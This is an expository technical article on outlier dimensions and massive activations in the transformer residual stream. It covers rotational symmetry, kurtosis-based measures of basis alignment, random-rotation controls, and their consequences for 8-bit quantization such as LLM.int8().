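# Outlier Dimensions and Basis Alignment in the Transformer Residual Stream

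## The residual stream and why its coordinates should not matter

The transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents each piece of a text as a vector, an ordered list of numbers called coordinates. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an output from the vector and adds that output back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. No coordinate should have a special role, because an engineer could replace all the coordinates with mixtures of one another, adjust the network's weights to match, and obtain a network that behaves identically. In trained transformers, however, a few coordinates carry values far larger than the rest on almost any text. These are called outlier dimensions.

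The mismatch matters for quantization, which means storing or computing with numbers in fewer bits (4 or 8, say, instead of 16). Quantization loses accuracy when a few extreme values stretch the range that those bits have to cover. The mismatch also matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, because it is unclear whether it makes sense to study single coordinates at all.

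### The parts of a transformer

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the residual stream at each position in the text starts as the vector of the token at that position. The number of coordinates in each vector, usually written d, runs from hundreds in small models to thousands in large ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models both have d = 2,880, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

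Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The block then takes the weighted sum of the values, and an output matrix converts it back into a vector with d coordinates. Each attention block runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

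The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, and multiplies by an output matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use "neuron" only for these values and call the entries of any other vector units or dimensions. The distinction matters because neurons and residual stream coordinates behave differently.

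After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Perplexity, the usual measure of prediction quality, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a uniform guess among 20 tokens.

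*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of the residual stream as a shared communication channel that does no processing of its own. A block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have written.

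One more component sits between the stream and each block. A normalization layer rescales the vector to a standard size before the block reads it, which keeps training stable. The version in many current models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies the result by a learned gain:

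RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ xⱼ² )

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that this subtraction helped little, and in their tests RMSNorm, which omits it, performed comparably and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent.

### Rotating the stream

Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing language models, states this as a theorem and gives a line-by-line proof. The simplest case is a model whose normalization uses one scale α for all coordinates instead of a separate gain for each, so that N(x) = α · x / RMS(x).

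Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by R preserves lengths, because the squared length of Rx is xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx. Rotations and reflections are both orthogonal, and the literature tends to call both "rotations". We now change the model as follows.

1. Replace the embedding vector of every token by R times that vector. The stream then starts as Rx where it used to be x.
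2. Leave the normalization alone. RMS(x) depends only on the length of x, which R preserves, so N(Rx) = α · Rx / RMS(x) = R · N(x). Normalizing the rotated vector gives the rotated version of the normalized vector.
3. Replace every matrix A that reads from the stream by ARᵀ. The block now computes ARᵀ · R · N(x) = A · N(x), exactly what it computed before. R has canceled.
4. Replace every matrix B that writes to the stream by RB. If the block's internal result is h, it used to add Bh to the stream and now adds RBh.
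5. The addition gives Rx + RBh = R(x + Bh). The stream is again the rotated version of the original stream, and the argument repeats at the next block.
6. Replace the unembedding matrix U by URᵀ. The last R cancels, and the model outputs the same probabilities as before.

The argument holds whatever a layer computes between reading from the stream and writing to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation is gone before the nonlinear step and that the output matrix restores it afterwards. The same holds for attention, because the queries, keys and values are unchanged, and so are the scores and weighted sums computed from them. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) also applies a second rotation to the queries and keys inside each attention block, which cancels in their dot product. The rotation of the stream must cover the whole model at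 once, since rotating a single layer would break it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, stresses that the symmetry couples all the matrices that touch the stream, across every layer.

A numerical example with a two-coordinate stream shows the cancellation. Let x = (7, 1) and α = 1. The root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the normalized vector is (1.4, 0.2). Suppose the block has a single neuron that reads with weights (2, 1), so its input is 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 3. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones, including this 3, unchanged. The neuron writes along (1, −1), adding (3, −3), and the stream becomes (10, −2).

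A 45-degree rotation sends any vector (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), so the stream becomes (4.24, 5.66). Its root mean square is still 5, and the normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13). The reading weights rotate to (0.71, 2.12), and the neuron's input is 0.71 × 0.85 + 2.12 × 1.13, which is again 3. The writing direction rotates to (1.41, 0), so the block adds (4.24, 0) and the stream becomes (8.49, 5.66), which is the original result, (10, −2), rotated by 45 degrees. At the start, one coordinate was seven times the other, and after the rotation the two were of similar size. The neuron's input was the same in both cases, so the imbalance in this network came only from the choice of axes.

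### Where the symmetry stops

Only step 2 requires R to preserve length. Without normalization, any invertible matrix S would work, with layers writing to the residual stream through S and reading from it through S's inverse. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) follows the same order in its proof, starting with networks without normalization and then restricting the allowed matrices to orthogonal ones when normalization is added. The paper describes an attack that recovers a commercial model's output matrix from its answers to queries, and proves that no such attack can determine the matrix exactly, because transformed copies of the model give identical answers.

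A general S fails because the error it introduces varies by token, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it. Suppose S doubles the first coordinate. The vector (7, 1) becomes (14, 1), with a root mean square of 9.92, and undoing S after normalization gives (0.71, 0.10), about half of the correct (1.4, 0.2). For the vector (1, 7), the result is 97 percent of the correct one. Multiplying the entire stream by one constant is harmless, since the division removes it. Real implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, but the expression still depends only on the vector's length, so the argument still holds.

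Separate gains are a more serious complication, because multiplying coordinates by different numbers does not commute with mixing them. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only orthogonal changes that leave the model's output unchanged are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. Sweeney applied random changes of this kind to seven models, and their output scores moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs at random in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm does not permit it, moved the scores by 105.8. Folding the gains into the neighboring weight matrices restores full rotational freedom without changing the model's function.

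LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out one direction, the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation is allowed only if it preserves or reverses that direction. This is a weak restriction because all rotations of the remaining d − 1 dimensions are available, and the special direction makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, so it does not distinguish any coordinate from the others. We can also fold the mean subtraction into the weights, as with the gains.

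Unlike the residual stream, feed-forward neurons cannot be rotated freely. Ferrando and colleagues start from a network of two matrices with nothing in between, where inserting a rotation and its inverse between the matrices has no effect. This is no longer true when a nonlinearity acts on each number separately between the rotation and its inverse. For example, if two neurons receive (3, −3), ReLU gives (3, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0). The network's output therefore depends on the axes on which ReLU acts.

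This is the standard example of a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained the distinction in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using activation functions as their example. They contrasted neurons with word embeddings, whose axes one can scramble freely as long as the next layer unscrambles them. They also cautioned that a privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask whether features (the properties of the input that a network represents) lie along the axes, but does not guarantee that they do.

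### What the symmetry predicts

If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, a feature's direction should be unrelated to them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) concluded in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature should therefore put about 1/√d of its size on each coordinate. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the d coordinates add up to the squared length of the vector, so if no coordinate has an advantage, each square is on average 1/d of the total.

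For the gpt-oss models, with d = 2,880, the typical share is about 1.9 percent, so a feature of length 100 would have values of around 2 across all 2,880 coordinates. Some would be larger by chance, but not by much, because the coordinates of a random direction behave almost like draws from a bell curve. Fewer than one random direction in 500 would have any coordinate above five times the typical size. Adding up many features, each in its own random direction, gives a vector that is also spread evenly across the coordinates.

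Trained models violate this prediction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the question because Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other in the same stream. In their model, which had 200 million parameters and d = 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached values above 6. Such values are in the extreme tail, and this many coordinates would not reach them by chance in a random basis.

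Because of this symmetry, training the same architecture twice from different random starting weights should also produce unrelated axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same thing and carry the same information in their streams while no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports roughly unrelated axes across nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small open research model. The rotation that best maps one run's stream onto another's is as far from no rotation as a random rotation would be, to within 0.1 percent.

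However, the distance is a weak test. The squared distance between a rotation and the identity is 2d minus twice the sum of the rotation's diagonal entries, so rotations whose diagonal entries are nearly all zero get about the same score. Reordering the axes produces such a diagonal, so two models could share many of their axes in a different order and still look randomly rotated by this measure.

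de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used a comparison that does not depend on the order. They fed 627 sentences to pairs of models, matched each coordinate of one model to the single most correlated coordinate of the other, and checked the match on sentences they had held out. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. A rotation fitted to maximize the match did far better than the models' own axes, so most of the shared structure does not lie along coordinates. The two papers are compatible on this reading: the axes are mostly arbitrary, with a slight and consistent preference that a coarse measure misses.

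The prediction fails strongly for a few outlier dimensions and slightly for the axes as a whole. What this failure means depends on which of three easily confused claims we have in mind: that the architecture makes certain axes special, that training does, or that the trained model depends on them. The derivation concerns only the architecture. It shows that every rotated copy of a model predicts equally well, but not which copy training will produce.

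De Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes through training. With random starting weights, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of training it had grown to 0.014, as we would expect if most of the advantage comes from the training process and little from the architecture. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained transformers with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers, and these learned about as well as an ordinary transformer. This suggests that a model doesn't need aligned axes in its stream, even though ordinary training produces them.

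## How to measure alignment with the coordinate axes

To measure how strongly a trained model's activations (the values it computes as it processes text) align with its coordinate axes, we need a measure that is high when a few coordinates dominate and has a known value when the axes are arbitrary. Researchers use several such measures, which can give very different results for the same activations.

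### Counting large values

The simplest measure counts residual stream values x with |x| > 6. Dettmers used this definition of an outlier, and Elhage and colleagues adopted it in their 2023 study of privileged bases. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through their model and counted the coordinates in each layer that exceeded this threshold at least once.

The number of values beyond the threshold of 6 depends on the overall scale of the stream, which doesn't affect the model's behavior because normalization removes it. If all 1,280 coordinates of Elhage and colleagues' model followed a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, we would expect less than one value beyond the threshold in the whole batch. With a standard deviation of 1.5, we would expect about eight in every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues checked that 6 picked out the extreme tail in their models and that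 other thresholds gave similar results, but each new model needs the same check.

### Two measures called kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of values are, without a threshold. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compute it across the d coordinates of a single token's vector, whose mean is μ:

kurtosis(x) = (1/d) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)⁴ / [ (1/d) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)² ]²

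Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. The fourth power gives large deviations most of the weight. Dividing by the squared variance removes the effect of scale, so doubling every coordinate does not change the kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues average the kurtosis over many tokens.

If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis should be close to 3. Elhage and colleagues generate a random direction in the standard way, by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescaling the vector to length 1. Rescaling does not affect kurtosis, so the coordinates have the kurtosis of a Gaussian, which is 3. A token's vector is a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength on that token. If every feature has its own random direction, each coordinate of the sum is a weighted sum of Gaussian draws, which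 is also Gaussian. Because the number of coordinates is finite, the expected value is slightly below 3; at d = 1,280 it is 2.995.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average in the opposite order. They first compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over n tokens, writing xₜⱼ for coordinate j on token t, and then compare the d sizes:

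sⱼ = √( (1/n) · Σₜ xₜⱼ² )

Kurt = (1/d) · Σⱼ sⱼ⁴ / [ (1/d) · Σⱼ sⱼ² ]²

This version equals 1 when all coordinates have the same size and approaches d when a single coordinate dominates.

Papers call both quantities kurtosis, but they are on different scales, so their values can't be compared. Gaussian noise scores 3 on the per-token version and 1 on the version of He and colleagues. The difference between the two also depends on the data, so we can't convert one to the other by subtracting a constant. Suppose we have 1,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and on each token we add 100 to a newly chosen random coordinate. The per-token kurtosis is about 825, but the other version gives 1 because all the coordinates have the same root-mean-square size over many tokens. If we instead add 10,000 to one fixed coordinate on one token in every thousand, the average per-token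 kurtosis is about 4, because nearly all the tokens are still plain noise, while the other version gives about 980, close to its maximum.

The average depends on which tokens it includes. Kaul and colleagues report the first token of each text separately. In the largest model they trained in the usual way, mean kurtosis was 1,657 for first tokens and 352 for the others. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the rest in most models.

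He and colleagues also use a max-to-median ratio, which is closer to the practical problem of quantization because it compares the largest value with a typical one:

MMR = meanₜ ( maxⱼ |xₜⱼ| / medianⱼ |xₜⱼ| )

The ratio of the largest coordinate magnitude to the median magnitude is 1 when all coordinates have the same magnitude, and it has no upper limit. Gaussian noise with 1,000 coordinates gives about 5. In the training runs of He and colleagues, this ratio correlated strongly with their kurtosis measure.

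### One outlier plus noise

Kaul and colleagues analyze a toy vector that shows what these numbers mean. It has the form x = α·eᵢ + z, where eᵢ is 1 at coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let d = 1,000 and α = 100. The mean of the coordinates is 0.1, and the variance is

(α²/d)(1 − 1/d) + 1 = 10.99.

The average fourth power of the distance from the mean is about 99,664, and the 999 ordinary coordinates contribute only 3 of this. The kurtosis is therefore 99,664 / 10.99², or about 825.

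With α = 10 the same formula gives 11, and with α = 1,000 it gives 996, which is close to the maximum of roughly d for a vector with one outlier. Kaul and colleagues conclude that kurtosis grows in proportion to model width when the outlier is at least as large as d, so a higher value in a wider model does not necessarily mean a more extreme outlier.

A random rotation turns eᵢ into a random direction, whose coordinates are typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in size. The single value of 100 becomes 1,000 values of around 3. Together with the noise, they form a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the kurtosis falls to about 3. Kaul and colleagues derive the same result for a rotation that divides the outlier equally among all the coordinates.

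The table gives each measure before and after a random rotation. The kurtosis of coordinate sizes needs many tokens, so we assume the outlier is in the same coordinate for every token.

| Measure | Original axes | After a random rotation | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coordinates with \|x\| > 6 | 1 | about 70 | 0 to d |
| Per-token kurtosis | 825 | about 3 | 1 to about d |
| Kurtosis of coordinate sizes (He and colleagues) | 827 | about 2.6 | 1 to d |
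| Max-to-median ratio | 148 | about 5 | 1 upward |

The threshold count rises after rotation, when it should fall. Rotation removes the outlier but makes all the coordinates moderately large, so about 70 of them now exceed 6. The other measures fall sharply because they compare coordinates with one another instead of with a fixed number.

### The rotation control

Multiplying every recorded activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix R and recomputing the measure gives a baseline for the same model and text. The model's weights do not change, because the rotation only describes the recorded vectors in different coordinates. R preserves lengths and angles, so any part of the measure that disappears after the rotation was due to basis alignment.

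When Elhage and colleagues applied this control, the per-token kurtosis fell from far above 3 to almost exactly 3. The kurtosis of a single vector with 1,000 coordinates would typically differ from 3 by about 0.15 by chance, so averaging over many tokens or several rotations is safer.

The random-rotation control also works for measures unrelated to size. De Varda and colleagues repeated their coordinate matching with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, replacing the second model's coordinates with small regions of the scan. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell in all 12 models both times. They also fitted linear predictors of linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and computed the kurtosis of the predictors' weights. In every model, the weights were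 concentrated on fewer coordinates before rotation than after.

We cannot tell from a drop of this kind how many coordinates are responsible. If one coordinate holds most of the variance, a random rotation mixes some of that variance into all the others, which can weaken their match to whatever they are compared with. Repeating the test without the largest coordinates would help show whether the drop comes from a few outliers or from a preference across many axes.

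### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the concentration of vectors in a few directions, which need not be coordinate axes. A common measure is the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the successive principal components, this share is λ₁ / Σₖ λₖ. Rotating the activations also rotates their principal components but leaves every λ unchanged, so the rotation control does not change PC1's share. It also preserves the distances and cosine similarities between tokens.

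Strong anisotropy can occur without an outlier dimension. If tokens differ only along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), PC1 accounts for all the variance, but every coordinate has the same size. De Varda and colleagues found a milder case in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where all coordinates load on one shared direction with the same sign.

The reverse is also possible, because PCA subtracts the mean, so a constant value has no effect on PC1. If the toy outlier is +100 on every token, PC1's share of the variance is about 0.1 percent. If the outlier's sign varies at random, the share is 91 percent. The measures in the table give the same values in both cases.

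A derivation by He and colleagues helps connect anisotropy and basis alignment. Let X be the matrix with one row per token, and let C = XᵀX/n. The diagonal entries of C are the squared sizes sⱼ², and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the activations are scaled so that their average square is 1, their kurtosis, as He and colleagues define it, is the average squared diagonal entry. Rotating the activations can change the diagonal entries, but it doesn't change the sum of all the squared entries of C. Anisotropy determines that sum, and basis alignment determines how much of it is on the diagonal.

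To estimate how many directions the vectors effectively occupy, let r be the square of the sum of C's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. The kurtosis of coordinate sizes cannot exceed d/r on any set of axes. Its baseline is the average after a random rotation, which is about 1 + 2/r. The toy example has r = 1.21, which gives the maximum of 827 and the baseline of 2.6 in the table. Because the baseline ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the anisotropy, we need the rotation control to find it.

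De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the two models' patterns of similarity between sentences, which rotation does not affect, became more alike throughout training, while the match between their individual coordinates peaked early, fell and then partly recovered.

### What the measures miss

A per-token kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that there is none. Elhage and colleagues point out that features with Gaussian strengths would also produce it. If a model had exactly one feature on each axis, and the strength of every feature followed the same Gaussian, each coordinate would have a clear meaning, yet the kurtosis would be 3 before and after rotation. The measure works better if features are sparse, meaning each is active on only a few tokens,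 as Elhage and colleagues expect many to be. If each feature in this example were active on a tenth of tokens, the kurtosis would be about 30.

Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that the eigenvalues of the rotation between two training runs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a random rotation. Like the paper's distance measure, this test would probably fail to detect that two runs share the same axes in a different order, because the eigenvalues of a random reordering of many axes also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

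A direction can also be special without lying on an axis. For example, moving the normalized stream along a token's unembedding vector raises that token's score faster than moving it in any other direction. When we rotate the whole model, this vector rotates too and has the same effect, so measures based on coordinates do not detect it.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, argues that the unembedding vector of the token the model currently predicts organizes the rest of the stream. Guda removed each prompt's component along this vector and ranked the remaining directions by how much they varied between prompts. In ten models, Guda then scrambled groups of these directions at every step of text generation. On average, the output changed after 1.2 tokens when the group with the most variance was scrambled, after 5.6 for the next group,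 and after 22.9 for 12 random directions.

This is good evidence that high-variance directions affect the output sooner than random ones, but weak evidence that the predicted token's vector organizes them. In Guda's measurements, that vector accounts for little of the variance between prompts, so removing it should barely change the ranking. The top group is probably close to the ordinary leading principal components. Those could overlap with outlier dimensions, and part of the effect would then be basis alignment.

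Guda also emphasizes that the vector is 84 to 87 degrees away from the main directions of variance. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction makes an angle of about 87 degrees with any fixed ten-dimensional subspace, so a nearly right angle is unsurprising. A better test would repeat the analysis with the predicted token's vector replaced by another token's vector or a random direction. In a forum post about the work, Guda acknowledges that the existing control makes no such substitution and lists the comparison with other tokens as future work.

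## Outlier dimensions and massive activations in trained models

The large values these measures detect follow two different patterns. Outlier dimensions have large values on most tokens. Massive activations are far more extreme values that appear in a few coordinates on only a few tokens, usually including the first. Papers often call both "outliers" and treat them as one phenomenon. For example, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as extreme values at a single token position, then cites research on outlier dimensions as evidence that massive activations obstruct quantization.

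Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) coined the term "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude at one layer was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Massive values appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also had them on other punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

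Sun and colleagues then checked whether the coordinates with massive activations were the outlier features described in *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). They looked for coordinates that exceeded 6 in more than 25 percent of layers and on more than 6 percent of tokens, in at least 91 of 100 texts. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

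Qiu, Huang et al. (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call outlier dimensions "residual sinks", by analogy with attention sinks, the tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani et al. (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call the tokens and coordinates with massive activations "spike tokens" and "spike channels". They observe that the spike channels spike together, in almost fixed proportions.

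| | Outlier dimension | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Most tokens | The first token; in some models also punctuation and a few common words |
| Coordinates | A few fixed ones: 1 to 7 in the models that Dettmers and colleagues tested, 10 and 25 in the two LLaMA2 models | A few fixed ones, often two |
| Layers | Most or all layers in large models | Intermediate layers |
| Typical size | 3 to 20 times the largest ordinary values | Often above 1,000, and at least about 1,000 times the median |
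| Usual test | At least 6, in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of positions | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median |
| Names | Outlier feature, rogue dimension, residual sink | Massive activation, spike |

Averaging over tokens can make a massive activation look like an outlier dimension. Suppose a coordinate has an ordinary magnitude of 0.2 on every token of a 2,000-token text except the first, where it reaches 2,000. Its average magnitude is about 1.2, six times the typical value, but its median is still 0.2. A high median therefore indicates an outlier dimension, while an ordinary median with an extreme maximum indicates a massive activation.

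### LLM.int8() and the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

Dettmers and colleagues came across outlier dimensions while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers. The simplest method, absmax quantization, multiplies a set of values by 127 divided by their largest magnitude and rounds the results to whole numbers. If the largest magnitude is 3.5, the rounding step is 0.028. A single value of 60 increases the step to 0.47, so every value below about 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero.

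Under their definition, a coordinate is an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at 6 percent or more of positions in the text. They chose the magnitude threshold because 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once every coordinate above it was given higher precision. They set the other two thresholds so that only one coordinate in their smallest model would qualify.

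They measured the inputs to the attention matrices and to the first feed-forward matrix. In these models, most of those inputs have passed through a normalization layer, so their sizes can't be compared directly with the values in the thousands that Sun and colleagues found in the raw residual stream.

The table gives their results for ten models, ordered by perplexity on web text. The GPT-2 models come from OpenAI, the fairseq models from Meta and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The last column is the median magnitude of each model's most common outlier.

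| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
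| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from about 62 percent to 100 percent, and the outliers' typical magnitude more than doubled. Dettmers and colleagues called this a phase shift, and ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. However, the models on either side of the shift come from different developers who used different training software, so some of the jump could reflect the model family rather than size. Meta's series has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters that could test this.

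Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the results against perplexity, saw a gradual exponential rise, and concluded that the change is not sudden. The number of outlier dimensions supports this conclusion because it never falls as perplexity improves, although it can fall as model size increases, from four in a 1.3-billion-parameter model to two in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The evidence is weaker for the share of layers, which still jumps between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model even though they are close in perplexity (13.8 and 13.3) as well as in size.

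To see whether the models needed these coordinates, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero. They first did this at the input to attention, one layer at a time, which lowered the average of each token's largest attention weight from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. They then removed the coordinates, of which there were at most seven, throughout the model, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent. Removing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1 percent.

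An 8-bit method therefore has to represent these few coordinates accurately. Giving each token's vector its own scale doesn't help, because nearly every vector contains the same outliers. Giving each coordinate its own scale would isolate them, but we could not undo those scales after the matrix multiplication, which has already added the coordinates together. The remedy in LLM.int8() is to split the multiplication in two:

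1. Collect the coordinates in which any input value reaches 6. Call this set O.
2. Multiply the coordinates in O by their rows of the weight matrix in 16-bit precision.
3. Quantize everything else to 8 bits, with one scale for each token and one for each column of the weight matrix, and multiply.
4. Convert the 8-bit result back by multiplying by the two scales, and add the 16-bit result.

About 99.9 percent of the values go through the 8-bit path. For the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with plain absmax quantization, 16.48 with the separate scales but no split, and 12.45 with the split. The method cut the memory needed for BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 1.96, but increased the time to generate a token on the same hardware from 239 to 253 milliseconds.

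### Small models with outliers, and large ones without

Outliers appear in models well below 6.7 billion parameters, the size at which they are sometimes said to begin. Dettmers and colleagues' table shows an outlier dimension at 117 million parameters. Elhage and colleagues found more in their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 per layer, partly because they counted any coordinate with even one value above 6. The LessWrong forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the behavior in a 12-million-parameter model that took less than 15 minutes to train on one GPU.

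Massive activations also appear in small models. Kaul and colleagues found both patterns in GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters), where certain coordinates were large at every position and had their most extreme values on the first token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected part of the stream for predicting the next token. These models also developed the usual extreme value on the first token, in a fixed coordinate, during training.

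Conversely, some large models have no outlier dimensions by the 2022 definition. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, found none in any of their 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models. Most variants still had none when they lowered the threshold to 4.2, the lowest value that left exactly one outlier in their 410-million-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained with a modified transformer block, kurtosis, as they define it, stayed below 10, and prediction loss matched that of a standard model.

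Coordinates may still differ even when none counts as an outlier under a fixed threshold. Even so, these results make it hard to treat 6.7 billion parameters as a general cutoff. That figure applies to a particular group of models from before 2023, and how a model is built and trained appears to matter at least as much as its size.

### Separating the two in current models

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared four recent open models on the same texts. They recorded each model's residual stream at every layer and sorted the coordinates by their average magnitude across layers.

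| Model | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 on the first token | Coordinate 1423 is large on most tokens |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent; the largest value is 38.5 | Coordinate 1572 is the largest across tokens |
| GPT-OSS | None found (disputed) | Present |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Present | Present |

In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is both large on most tokens and extreme on the first. The complete separation of these two patterns that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2 therefore does not hold for every model. Coordinate 1806 is also extreme on the first token, but it is not persistently large on the others. Qwen3-Next has an outlier dimension even though no value in its residual stream comes near 100, the threshold for a massive activation. Its outlier dimension therefore cannot be a by-product of averaging in a few extreme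 tokens.

Qwen3-Next differs from Qwen3-235B in several ways, including a gate that scales the output of attention. Qiu and colleagues credit this gate with reducing the extreme values. They also made a more controlled comparison using 2-billion-parameter models they trained themselves. In these models, they replaced standard attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens through softmax. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 510. They report that the change eliminated massive activations but left outlier dimensions in place.

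A model can have outlier dimensions without massive activations, but every model in the table that has massive activations also has outlier dimensions.

GPT-OSS may be another example of a model with outlier dimensions but no massive activations, but measurements of it conflict. Each of its attention heads has an extra learned score that can absorb attention without assigning it to any token. Qiu and colleagues argue that this removes the need for massive activations, and they report none on real tokens. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded a value of 43,008 in the residual stream of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. That is about 7,200 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector.

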